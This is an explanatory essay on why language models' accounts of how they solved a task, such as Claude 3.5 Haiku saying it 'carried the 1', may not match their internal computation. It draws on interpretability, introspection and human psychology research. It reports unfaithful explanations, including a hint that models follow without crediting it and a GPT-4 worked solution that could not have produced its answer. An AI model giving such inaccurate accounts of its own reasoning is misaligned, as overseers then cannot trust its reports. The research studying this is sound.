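# Dissociation between explaining a procedure and executing it in neural networks

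## What does it mean to explain one procedure and run another?

A language model that can add two numbers can usually also explain how to add them, but its explanation may not match the procedure it used. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model developed by Anthropic, where the researchers work. The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations and correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

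### The addition and the answer about it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. To produce each token, the network runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. The result depends on the text so far and on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The researchers had asked for the answer in one word, so the model could not write out its working and had to do any arithmetic inside forward passes. If it had written out the columns first, later passes could have used those digits, and a written carried 1 might have contributed to the calculation.

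To study the network's internal computation, Lindsey and colleagues built an approximate copy of the network out of "features", units that often respond to something a person can name, and traced which features drove which. For 36 + 59, they found a rough path and an exact one. Along the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for a sum near 92. The exact path used only last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 fed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which fed a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough to determine the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

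The model's account was partly right. It included 6 + 9, and the network did use something like a memorised table entry for 6 + 9, as many people do. But the carry has no counterpart in the traced circuit. In column addition, the tens digit is 9 because 3 + 5 plus the carried 1 is 9. In the circuit as the researchers drew it, the rough estimate determines the tens digit, and no 1 is carried from the ones.

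To check whether the model adds differently in conversation than when it sees a bare sum, the researchers traced the 95 in the conversation that contained their question. They found the same set of features as before. They did not trace the words "carried the 1", so the case shows a mismatch between the computation and the sentence, but the origin of the sentence has to be inferred.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they caution that each traced circuit captures only a small fraction of what the model does. A carry could therefore be at work outside the traced circuit. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) calls the 2025 circuit results suggestive but not definitive. In experiments on another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Dalton could read from the model's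 internal activity whether a column was due to receive a carry. But when he swapped that activity between matched problems, the answer rarely changed in the way that a changed carry would change it. One technique succeeded on at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another succeeded on none. Finding information about carries in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. It is about right to say that the known route to 95 does not go through a carry, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that Claude never carries.

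### Anthropic's conjecture

Developers train a model like Claude in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. Later, in preference training, developers make the network more likely to produce responses that people favour or that a model of people's preferences scores highly.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), offers a guess about how these stages could produce the mismatch. It says the mismatch "may reflect" two kinds of learning. The model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" directly, without any such hints, so it develops its own strategies. The research paper states without hedging that the two learning processes are different. The hedged version fits the evidence better,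 because tracing features shows what a finished network does but doesn't show which texts made it that way. A direct test would retrain a network without the explanations and check whether it could still add. The Claude study did not do this.

One finding makes the guess easier to believe. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, including a table of astronomical observation times and a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year in that citation, the network in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. Being able to add helps a network predict texts like these, even though they don't explain how to add.

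Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state, such as the rule for carrying a digit, from procedural knowledge, which a person shows by doing a task, whether or not they can state it. When applied to a network, these terms describe abilities and do not settle whether the network stores the two kinds of knowledge separately.

### "How is this done?" and "How did you do this?"

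A general explanation of how something is done can be correct whatever the speaker does, but a self-account, which explains how the speaker did it, is correct only if it describes the speaker's own computation. Claude's reply, "carry the 1", was worded as a self-account but gave a general explanation. It correctly describes how addition is done but, as far as anyone can tell, not how Claude did it. People often ask "how did you get that?" when they want a way to check the answer, and the reply was a good one for that purpose.

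A model can also describe itself correctly without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a network that does carry digits internally when adding might recite the textbook method and be right by coincidence. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore require a self-account to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes.

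Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that a model produces an explanation through further computation on a text that already contains the answer, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever produced the answer. The explanation may therefore not be grounded, since the model could build a plausible story from the question and the answer alone. But the architecture doesn't rule out grounding, because attention layers move information between token positions, so later passes can in principle draw on the internal results of earlier ones.

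### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Complaints that a model "cannot explain what it does" cover at least three situations, and they call for different evidence.

Sometimes a model explains a procedure correctly but fails to execute it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) compares such models to patients who can describe actions that they cannot perform. In its opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, and answered that 9.11 is larger by 0.21. This is not a clear case of the gap, because the model's explanation was also wrong. It reasoned that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which supports the opposite conclusion. In a clear case, the model would state a rule correctly and then break it. Anyone who can compare decimals could spot this without the model describing how it reached its answer.

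The 36 + 59 case is different because Haiku gets the right answer but gives a false account of how it did so. Its explanation of column addition is correct as a general description of the procedure. Only looking inside the network reveals the mismatch, so the evidence for it depends heavily on the quality of the interpretability tools.

A system can also execute a procedure correctly but give no account of it, as when it sorts items by a rule it learned from examples but gives no answer when asked for the rule. This case is harder to identify in language models because they nearly always give some answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) illustrates the problem with a task other than executing a procedure. The experiment altered a model's internal activity on some trials and asked the model whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer on every trial that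 could be counted, so the answer itself carried no information about whether the activity had been altered. The model's confidence in that answer did carry some information, separating altered from unaltered trials with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A hypothesis in three parts

Anthropic's remark, put more strongly than Anthropic put it, becomes a hypothesis about language models in general. It makes three claims:

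- A network learns to explain procedures and to execute them from different material.
- It uses different mechanisms for the two.
- Nothing in its training makes its account follow its computation.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. For instance, different material does not guarantee different mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Likewise, an accurate account does not require a shared mechanism. Developers could teach a network to recite a correct description of two-path addition, and the mechanism behind the recital might have no connection to the one that does the adding.

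A network that could execute a procedure after training on descriptions of it, without examples of its execution, would be strong evidence against the claim about material. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) comes close to showing this. Including instructions in the training data was not enough, but a staged curriculum worked better. The model first learned how instructions correspond to behaviour on one set of procedures, then trained on the instructions for others. Qwen3-14B then executed the test procedures with 37% average accuracy. That is far from reliable, and it required the first stage of training, but the model did learn to execute some procedures from their descriptions. A network that learned to state a rule after seeing only examples of its use would also be evidence against the claim.

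Explanation and execution run on the same weights, so the claim that they use different mechanisms has to mean that different parts of the network produce them. The best support would be a double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs execution but not explanation and another does the reverse. An internal change that alters both in matching ways would count against the claim. For 36 + 59, this would mean that disabling the rough path changes both the sum and the model's description of its method.

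Transcripts alone cannot establish whether a model uses the same mechanism to explain a procedure and to run it. Eftekharizadeh added to multiple-choice questions a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but in three of the four models he tested, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the sentence. The computation that produced the explanation may have ignored the hint or used it without naming it, and the transcript would look the same either way. Interventions on a model's internal activity can also mislead. In one model, shifting that activity along a direction that represented the hint had a clear effect on the explanation, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. Evidence of a shared mechanism therefore has to show a larger effect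 than this kind of control.

Evidence from Atkinson and colleagues suggests that executing a procedure and explaining it can share components, at least in a small setting. They trained models to choose between products for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, then asked the models how much weight each character gave to attributes such as price and noise. In models that reported these weights accurately, the components important for choosing resembled those important for reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34. In models that chose about as well but reported badly, the average was 0.08. A similarity of 0.34 is far from a complete match, but it would be unlikely if the two abilities were strictly separate.

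The same experiment shows that it is too strong to claim that nothing in training makes a network's accounts accurate. Pretraining scores the text a network predicts, whatever computation produced it, but accounts can become accurate even when training doesn't reward their accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues did not train their model on reports at all. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. However, of the Qwen3 models they compared by size, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of this recovery, and reporting five preference weights is much simpler than recounting the steps of a calculation.

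Developers can apparently train models to report on their own choices more accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on examples of accurate self-report raised those correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in subject areas that the further training had not covered. It also improved reports about preferences that the models had held before any of this training, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The size of the improvement suggests that ordinary training had done rather little to encourage accurate reports.

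## What can be learned from people who can do a task but cannot say how?

People can also carry out a procedure without being able to describe it, or the reverse. Psychologists have tested the two abilities separately since at least the 1960s, and the successes and mistakes of that work are relevant to testing language models. They started from a distinction in philosophy, where people disputed whether being able to do something is a matter of knowing facts.

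### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil memorises them and recites them correctly on demand, but he may still play badly if he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle thought the reverse was also possible, since a clever cook may never have considered any general proposition about cooking.

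Ryle's opponent, whom he calls the intellectualist, holds that knowing how to do something consists in knowing truths. Ryle argued that this leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version from three premises:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
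3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person has to contemplate that proposition.

Suppose that someone adds two numbers. By the first premise she uses her knowledge of how to add, by the second this is knowledge of a proposition, and by the third she has to contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so it requires knowledge of how to contemplate, which is knowledge of another proposition that she has to contemplate too. She would have to finish an endless series of contemplations before she could add. Since people do add, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

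Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, accepted the second premise but disputed the other two. People digest food without knowing how to digest it, so the first premise is plausible only for intentional actions. If contemplating a proposition need not be intentional, the regress stops there. They also denied that using knowledge requires contemplation at all, using Carl Ginet's example of a person who leaves a room by turning the doorknob automatically, without formulating the proposition that turning it opens the door. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, answers that people might contemplate propositions unconsciously. But the regress requires them to do so intentionally every time they act on what they know, and it's hard to see why we should believe that.

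Ryle's argument shows that not every step can require consulting a rule first, because consulting a rule is itself a step. But it doesn't show that know-how is something other than knowledge of facts, since people may use facts without consulting them.

The chess pupil is a harder problem for the intellectualist. On Stanley and Williamson's account, a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". They need the last phrase because a person can watch a swimmer, learn that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the phrase doesn't solve the problem, and other critics suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has made the idea more specific by comparing a practical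 representation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute. By that standard, whether a statement of column addition amounts to knowing how to add depends on whether the person or system following it can already carry out its steps.

This dispute has limited bearing on explanation, because even if know-how consists of true propositions, a person who has it may be unable to put them into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that requiring them to do so seems to confuse knowing how to perform a task with knowing how to explain it. Noë similarly distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing how it is done. A ski instructor who has never made a jump may have the second kind of knowledge, which is enough to give a general explanation.

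### Skills that outlast the memory of learning them

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known in research as H.M., and removed parts of his medial temporal lobes, including the hippocampus. H.M. kept his intelligence, his language and much of what he already knew, but could no longer remember new facts or events for more than a few minutes.

The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner asked the amnesic patient H.M. to draw a line between two outlines of a star while he could see his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. His times and errors fell within each day and across three days of training, although he didn't remember having done the task before. In a tactile maze with ten choice points, he never learned the correct sequence of turns, but he got faster over 80 trials.

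In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin's remark that Milner's mirror-tracing report included no control data. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) later found that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease acquired and kept the mirror-tracing skill as well as healthy people did, and that H.M. still had it after a year. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients on keeping a stylus on a rotating target, and all of them learned normally. H.M. scored below healthy participants when Corkin gave him similar tasks, but he too improved from day to day.

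Bzdak uses H.M. as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson, arguing that he knew how to perform the task but did not know that any particular way was a way to perform it. Defenders of intellectualism reply that H.M. could not begin until someone told him what the task was, so he did rely on a stated fact. That is a fair point about how he started, but he had the instructions on the first day as well, so they can't explain why he did better on the third.

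Tracing a star depends mostly on hand-eye coordination, unlike adding numbers. Cohen and Squire (1980), in *Preserved learning and retention of pattern-analyzing skill in amnesia*, therefore chose a task that involves little movement. They asked amnesic patients to read aloud sets of three words printed in mirror image. Some sets recurred and others appeared only once. On new words, the patients got faster at a normal rate over three days and kept most of the gain about three months later. On the recurring words, they fell behind healthy participants, who could also remember the words. Performance on the task can evidently draw on both a general skill and memory for particular items, and the amnesia mainly affected memory for the items.

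### A double dissociation, and how far to trust it

Findings like these are single dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains that a single dissociation may show only that one task is easier. Remembering a training session might demand more of the same resources than learning a skill does, so moderate damage would impair memory of the session first. To rule this out, researchers look for other patients with the reverse pattern.

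Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, reported such a pair using a weather forecasting game. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the usual version, in which the player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, predicts rain or sunshine, and then learns what the weather was. One card goes with rain on 75% of trials, another goes with sunshine on 75%, and the other two are weak clues, right 57% of the time. Because no card determines the outcome, remembering a single trial helps little, and players improve gradually as they learn the odds.

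Squire and Zola (1996), in *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems*, report that amnesic patients learning a probabilistic classification task improved from 50% correct, which is chance, to about 65% over 50 trials. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, had found that healthy people learn such tasks at the same rate. But the amnesic patients did badly on factual questions about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain, answered the questions well but did badly at learning the task.

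| Group | Learning to predict the weather | Memory for the training |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesic patients | Normal | Severely impaired |
| Parkinson's patients | Failed to learn | Intact |

If predicting used the same resources as answering the factual questions and were just easier, people who could answer the questions should also have been able to predict. Some could not, so the two tasks need at least partly different processes. But the questions were about the training session, and remembering which cards she saw is not the same as a patient explaining how to predict the weather from them. The experiment therefore separates learning from remembering more directly than it separates execution from explanation.

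Researchers also dispute whether the game measures a habit that players can't state. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults did poorly on it too, and her results suggest that players depend on explicit processes such as testing hypotheses. Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, considered the question still open twenty years after the original result. When they cut the training time per trial from 7 seconds to 3, players who learned by guessing and getting feedback ended up with less explicit knowledge, but their best accuracy did not drop significantly. Accuracy did drop among players who studied the cards and outcomes together. This favours the original reading, at least for learning from feedback.

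The knowledge that people have but cannot state may not all belong to one system. Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996), in *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, tested patients with Huntington's, which also damages the neostriatum. These patients were severely impaired at a probabilistic task of this kind but learned an artificial grammar normally, while amnesic patients perform both tasks normally. People can also lose some of the knowledge they can state and keep the rest. A patient called L.S.J. had lost much of her general knowledge, such as which artists painted famous works. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, she still knew facts related to her own skills in art, music, aviation and driving. She seems to have kept some ability to describe these skills as well as perform them.

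Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has two separate parts. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. It had no component reserved for concrete words such as "chair" or for abstract words such as "truth", but the two kinds of word relied on the same connections to different degrees. As a result, damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more, and severe damage to another set impaired concrete words more. Plaut also applied many random lesions of the same size in the same place. Their effects varied so much that a few chosen cases could have suggested a separation that the average did not support, which is a risk for neuropsychologists because they often have only a few cases.

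### Healthy people who cannot state the rule

In *Implicit learning of artificial grammars*, Arthur Reber (1967) asked students to memorise strings of letters. A small set of rules, which he didn't mention, determined which letters could follow which. He then told the students that the strings had followed rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed those rules. They did this well above chance, though they could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar implicitly.

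Shanks and St John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, objected that experiments like this one often test awareness of the wrong knowledge. A student may have noticed that certain pairs of letters often occur together, and judged new strings by the pairs they contained. The student would then score well and could report the pairs, but would still fail a question about the grammar. Shanks and St John proposed that a test of awareness must ask for the information that produced the performance, and must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. They concluded that few claims of unconscious learning had met both requirements.

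A simulated sugar factory brings the matter closer to explaining and executing. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the relationship between task performance and associated verbalizable knowledge*, had people choose the size of the workforce, turn by turn, so as to keep output near 9,000 tons. The computer calculated each new output as

output now = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random error of −1, 0 or 1,

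with output in thousands of tons and the workforce in hundreds. The factory is awkward to run because its previous output pushes against its next. Leaving the error aside, 700 workers turn an output of 5 into 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, which is on target. Keep the same 700 workers and the next output is 2 × 7 − 9 = 5. The solution is to set the workforce halfway between the last output and the target, so a player at 9 needs 900 workers to stay there.

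In people with no brain damage, practice improved how well they ran the factory but not how well they answered questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. This is closer to a separation between explaining and executing than anything in the weather game, but Shanks and St John's first requirement applies here too. Someone who remembers what worked the last time output was at 5 could run the factory well, know exactly what she was doing, and still do badly on general questions.

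Berry and Broadbent found that people who had received the instruction improved their control when they also had to talk through their choices while making them. The instruction could guide their actions, provided they brought it up at the time.

### False reasons and late reports

The factory questions were about how a system worked, whereas Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling more than we can know*, asked people to explain their own behavior. In one experiment they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and had shoppers choose the best. The shoppers tended to choose pairs further to the right. From left to right, the shares choosing each pair were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Asked for their reasons, shoppers talked about qualities of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

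Nisbett and Wilson based their explanation on a comparison between participants and outsiders. In several experiments, they described the situation to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence someone in it. These observers named much the same influences as the participants had, including ones that had made no difference. The participants therefore seemed to be working out a likely reason from common beliefs about why people do things, as the observers had to, rather than reporting what had happened in their own minds. The strongest evidence for this comes from cases where both groups named the same wrong cause, because agreement alone could mean that both were right.

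Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute the stocking result. They suggest that shoppers examined the pairs one after another and, finding no real difference, tended to favour a later one. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order of comparison, and "this pair seemed better" could be a true report of what settled the choice. This seems right about the stockings, and it shows how easily an experimenter can judge a person's explanation false because the experimenter has a different cause in mind. It doesn't explain why participants agreed with observers about influences that had no effect.

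The closest human case to false accounts of arithmetic comes from children. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 over a series of sessions. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or can notice that the two cancel and answer 18 at once. The researchers timed each answer and then asked the child how they had solved the problem. They took an answer within about four seconds as a sign of the shortcut, because these children needed much longer to add and subtract. Before first reporting the shortcut, nearly 90% of the children gave such fast answers while still saying they had done the calculation. Most began to report it within a few more problems.

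For a short time, these children used a new procedure but described the old one. Siegler and Stern inferred from the children's speed that they had used the shortcut, and some children may have known about it but thought they were supposed to calculate. Even so, the timing provided an independent check on the children's reports, and the stocking experiment had no such check.

### How a stated rule becomes a skill

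Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of cognitive skill*, explains how people can start from a verbal rule and eventually stop needing the words. In his theory, a learner first stores instructions as declarative knowledge, then uses general-purpose procedures to retrieve and follow them one at a time. This is slow and requires keeping the rule in mind, which is why beginners often mutter it to themselves.

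With practice, the mind builds task-specific procedures through two changes that Anderson calls knowledge compilation. In column addition, a beginner recalls the rule "if a column comes to more than 9, carry 1" and then applies it. Proceduralisation builds the rule into a new procedure, so that a total above 9 triggers the carry without any recall. Composition merges steps that regularly follow one another, such as writing the digit and carrying the 1, into a single step. Further practice makes the new procedures quicker and more selective. The learner may still remember the original rule and be able to recite it, or she may forget it without harming the skill.

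This account plausibly explains why an expert's explanation can be a little out of date. It is also consistent with Ryle's regress argument, because following a retrieved rule ultimately depends on procedures that the learner runs without consulting anything. However, it doesn't describe all learning. Reber's students never received a rule, and the children in Siegler and Stern's study used their shortcut before they could state it. Ryle believed that practice naturally comes before the rules that describe it.

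H.M. need not be an exception. He could hold instructions in mind for a few minutes, which may have been long enough to turn them into practised steps. He would then have kept the steps after forgetting the instructions.

### What carries over to language models

The methods used to study such people carry over best to neural networks. Shanks and St John's requirements apply to models as well as to students. Before concluding that a model can't state what it does, a researcher needs to ask about the rule the model actually uses, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind when making up the examples. A second model can take the role of Nisbett and Wilson's observers by reading the question and the answer and guessing how the first model got there. If the first model's account of itself is no more accurate than that guess, there is no reason to credit it with special access to its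 own computation. For example, an observer would have guessed the same explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave, that it "carried the 1".

Researchers can also test for a double dissociation more thoroughly in a neural network than neuropsychologists can in people, because they can disable one part of the network, restore it, and disable another part as often as they like. Neuropsychologists must compare different people with different injuries. But Plaut's result came from an artificial network, so his warning applies fully to any claim that modules inside a language model doubly dissociate.

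The comparison with amnesia is of limited use. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from a conversation once the text is gone, which resembles H.M.'s condition. But H.M. got better at mirror tracing from day to day, while the model's skills don't change between conversations. The model acquired its knowledge of both facts and procedures in training, so H.M.'s case gives no direct reason to expect the two to be separate inside it.

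The largest difference between people and language models is how they acquire the skill. An adult who says that she carried the 1 probably did so at school, digit by digit, for years. If she now adds some other way, her account describes a method she once used, and on Anderson's theory her practised method still contains much of the taught one. A language model has read the same rule and can follow it in writing, but it may never have executed it without writing out the steps. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require the network to work through the rule inside its forward passes before it finds a quicker way, although developers can imitate that order by training a model on written steps and gradually removing them. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced for 36 + 59 don't look like a shortened form of column addition. Haiku's explanation may therefore describe a method that it learned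 from people who used it, but never used internally itself.

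## Why would training on human text yield a textbook account?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, it gave the answer that most people who learned addition at school would give. Pretraining makes this answer likely because it adjusts a network to predict what people write, without any test of whether a sentence beginning "I added" is true of the network that produces it.

### What the loss measures

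In pretraining, the network reads a text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it predicted the tokens that did come next:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, T is the number of tokens, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the network gave the second token after reading the first. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, because log 1 is 0. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to lower the loss.

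The formula contains probabilities and nothing about how the network reached them. In the words of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." This gives a short argument about self-accounts:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the network gives to the tokens in the text.
2. Two networks with different circuits can give the same probabilities.
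3. Two such networks receive the same loss, even if a self-account is true of one and false of the other.

The loss itself therefore cannot favour a network whose explanation matches its method. If one network adds by carrying and another by Haiku's two paths, and both output 95 with the explanation that they carried the 1, their loss is the same, although the explanation is accurate only for the first.

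An example with invented numbers shows what the loss does favour. Suppose that when people write an answer to "how did you add that?", 90% describe carrying, 8% describe rounding and 2% describe something else. If a network gives these three kinds of answer the probabilities a, b and c, its average loss on the choice between them is

−(0.90 × log a + 0.08 × log b + 0.02 × log c).

This is lowest, at 0.375, when a, b and c are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Any other probabilities raise it by 0.90 × log(0.90/a) + 0.08 × log(0.08/b) + 0.02 × log(0.02/c).

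| Invented network | Carrying | Rounding | Something else | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the same proportions as people | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.375 |
| Adds by two paths and usually says so | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.938 |
| Adds by carrying and nearly always says so | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.479 |

The network whose explanations match the proportions in human text has the lowest loss, whatever circuit it uses to add. The network that carries, and describes carrying more consistently than people do, has a higher loss. The network that adds by two paths and describes them has by far the highest loss.

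Explanations of addition in real text vary with the writer, and the surrounding words show who is writing. After a page from a book of mental arithmetic tricks, an explanation that involves rounding is more likely, and a network that uses this context will have a lower loss. Pretraining therefore trains the network to predict how a particular writer would say they added. The network's own method of adding usually doesn't help with this prediction.

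Text about language models is an exception. Descriptions of the two paths Haiku uses to add are now public, and a network trained on them might repeat them when someone asks how it adds. Its account could then be accurate, but only because it was imitating researchers' explanations instead of schoolteachers'.

### Learning to add without reading an explanation

Human text also contains finished sums, and predicting their digits does require some procedure for calculating them correctly. Researchers can train small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sums alone to test whether learning such a procedure requires explanations.

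Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer network on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. The network had to write the highest digit of the answer first, so it couldn't start with the ones column as people do. One of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, added the two digits in a column without any carry, while others checked whether the columns to the right produced one. The network could solve 45 + 55, but it was unreliable on sums like 445 + 555, where a carry has to pass through several columns.

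Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, removed this weakness by using two or three layers and adding many more of the hard cases to the training data. They trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The networks' vocabulary contained only digits and arithmetic symbols, so their training data included no explanations in words. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

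The procedure that the researchers found works from left to right. It sorts each column into one of three classes:

- If the digits add to 10 or more, the column produces a carry.
- If they add to 8 or less, it does not.
- If they add to exactly 9, the result is uncertain, because it depends on whether a carry arrives from the right.

In 555 + 448, the hundreds and the tens each add to 9, so each column produces a carry only if it receives one. The ones add to 13, which sends a carry to the tens. The tens then send a carry to the hundreds, which also produce a carry, so the network can write the leading 1 of 1003 before any other digit. For each remaining digit, it adds the incoming carry to the column's own sum and keeps the last digit.

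Quirke and colleagues tested this account by intervening on four of the networks. When they copied internal activity between problems so that only the deciding carry changed, the affected digit of the answer changed and no others did. Copying activity that left the carry the same did not have this effect. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, while keeping a random set of 48 components retained none. These results are much better evidence of carrying than Dalton found in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, where swapping carry information rarely changed the answer as predicted.

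A network can therefore learn to carry from answers alone. This supports half of Anthropic's conjecture about Haiku, namely that a model can learn to add without being told how. It doesn't show that large models learn this way, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that it does. They used networks with about 10 million parameters and chose 60% of the training problems to include difficult cases. A large model is also trained on explanations, which may help it learn to add.

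### Could a network reuse its adding circuit to explain?

Many networks could reach the same loss, and the argument from the loss doesn't show which of them training will produce. A network uses the same weights to add and to explain, and training may favour simple solutions. Quirke and colleagues, for instance, used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero unless they help to lower the loss. If a network already computes a carry in order to add, using that result to write "carry the 1" could be simpler than building a separate mechanism for explanations. Its explanation would then be accurate even though the loss doesn't require it to be.

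The small transformers give this objection some support. All 27 of the accurate networks that could add used the same basic algorithm, even though the loss did not require a particular method. They differed in which head did which step and how many backups they had. Networks that learned both addition and subtraction also shared components between the two. One started with 48 components copied from an addition network and, after training, used 42 of them for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer. Networks that learned both operations from scratch shared components in a similar way.

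But addition and subtraction are very similar tasks, since both turn a pair of digits into one digit. Adding has much less in common with writing an English sentence about adding. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely distinct circuits for addition and subtraction in language models, so even these two tasks may not share much.

Reuse is also worthwhile only if the circuit's output helps predict what people write. In a network that carries, the circuit computes whether 6 + 9 exceeds 9, which determines whether a correct explanation of column addition mentions a carry. Haiku's rough path instead produces an estimate near 92. Explanations of column addition don't contain such estimates, so reusing this path would do little to predict the usual explanation. The objection therefore makes accurate accounts more likely where a network works as people do, but it gives little reason to expect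 one for 36 + 59.

### How closely explanations resemble human ones

If models learn to explain by imitating people, their explanations should share some human habits, including some that don't help us understand the model. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, looked for such habits in GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions. On average, three raters found an explanation in 64.3% of the answers and said they would have given a friend one for 62.5% of the questions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 answers, and many of these explanations named only some of the relevant causes or used illustrative examples, as people often do. The paper's table lists 79 selective explanations and 86 with illustrations, but its text gives 61 and 58.

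At most one explanation was misleading. Kunz and Kuhlmann thought this might be because another model had generated the instructions and produced easy ones. So they asked for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, which is about 0.742. The model's answer was 0.8117, and its explanation was that the fractions add to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117. But the fractions add to about 0.202, and 0.7117 + 0.54 is 1.2517. The explanation looks like a worked solution, with an intermediate result and a final step, but those steps can't have produced the answer.

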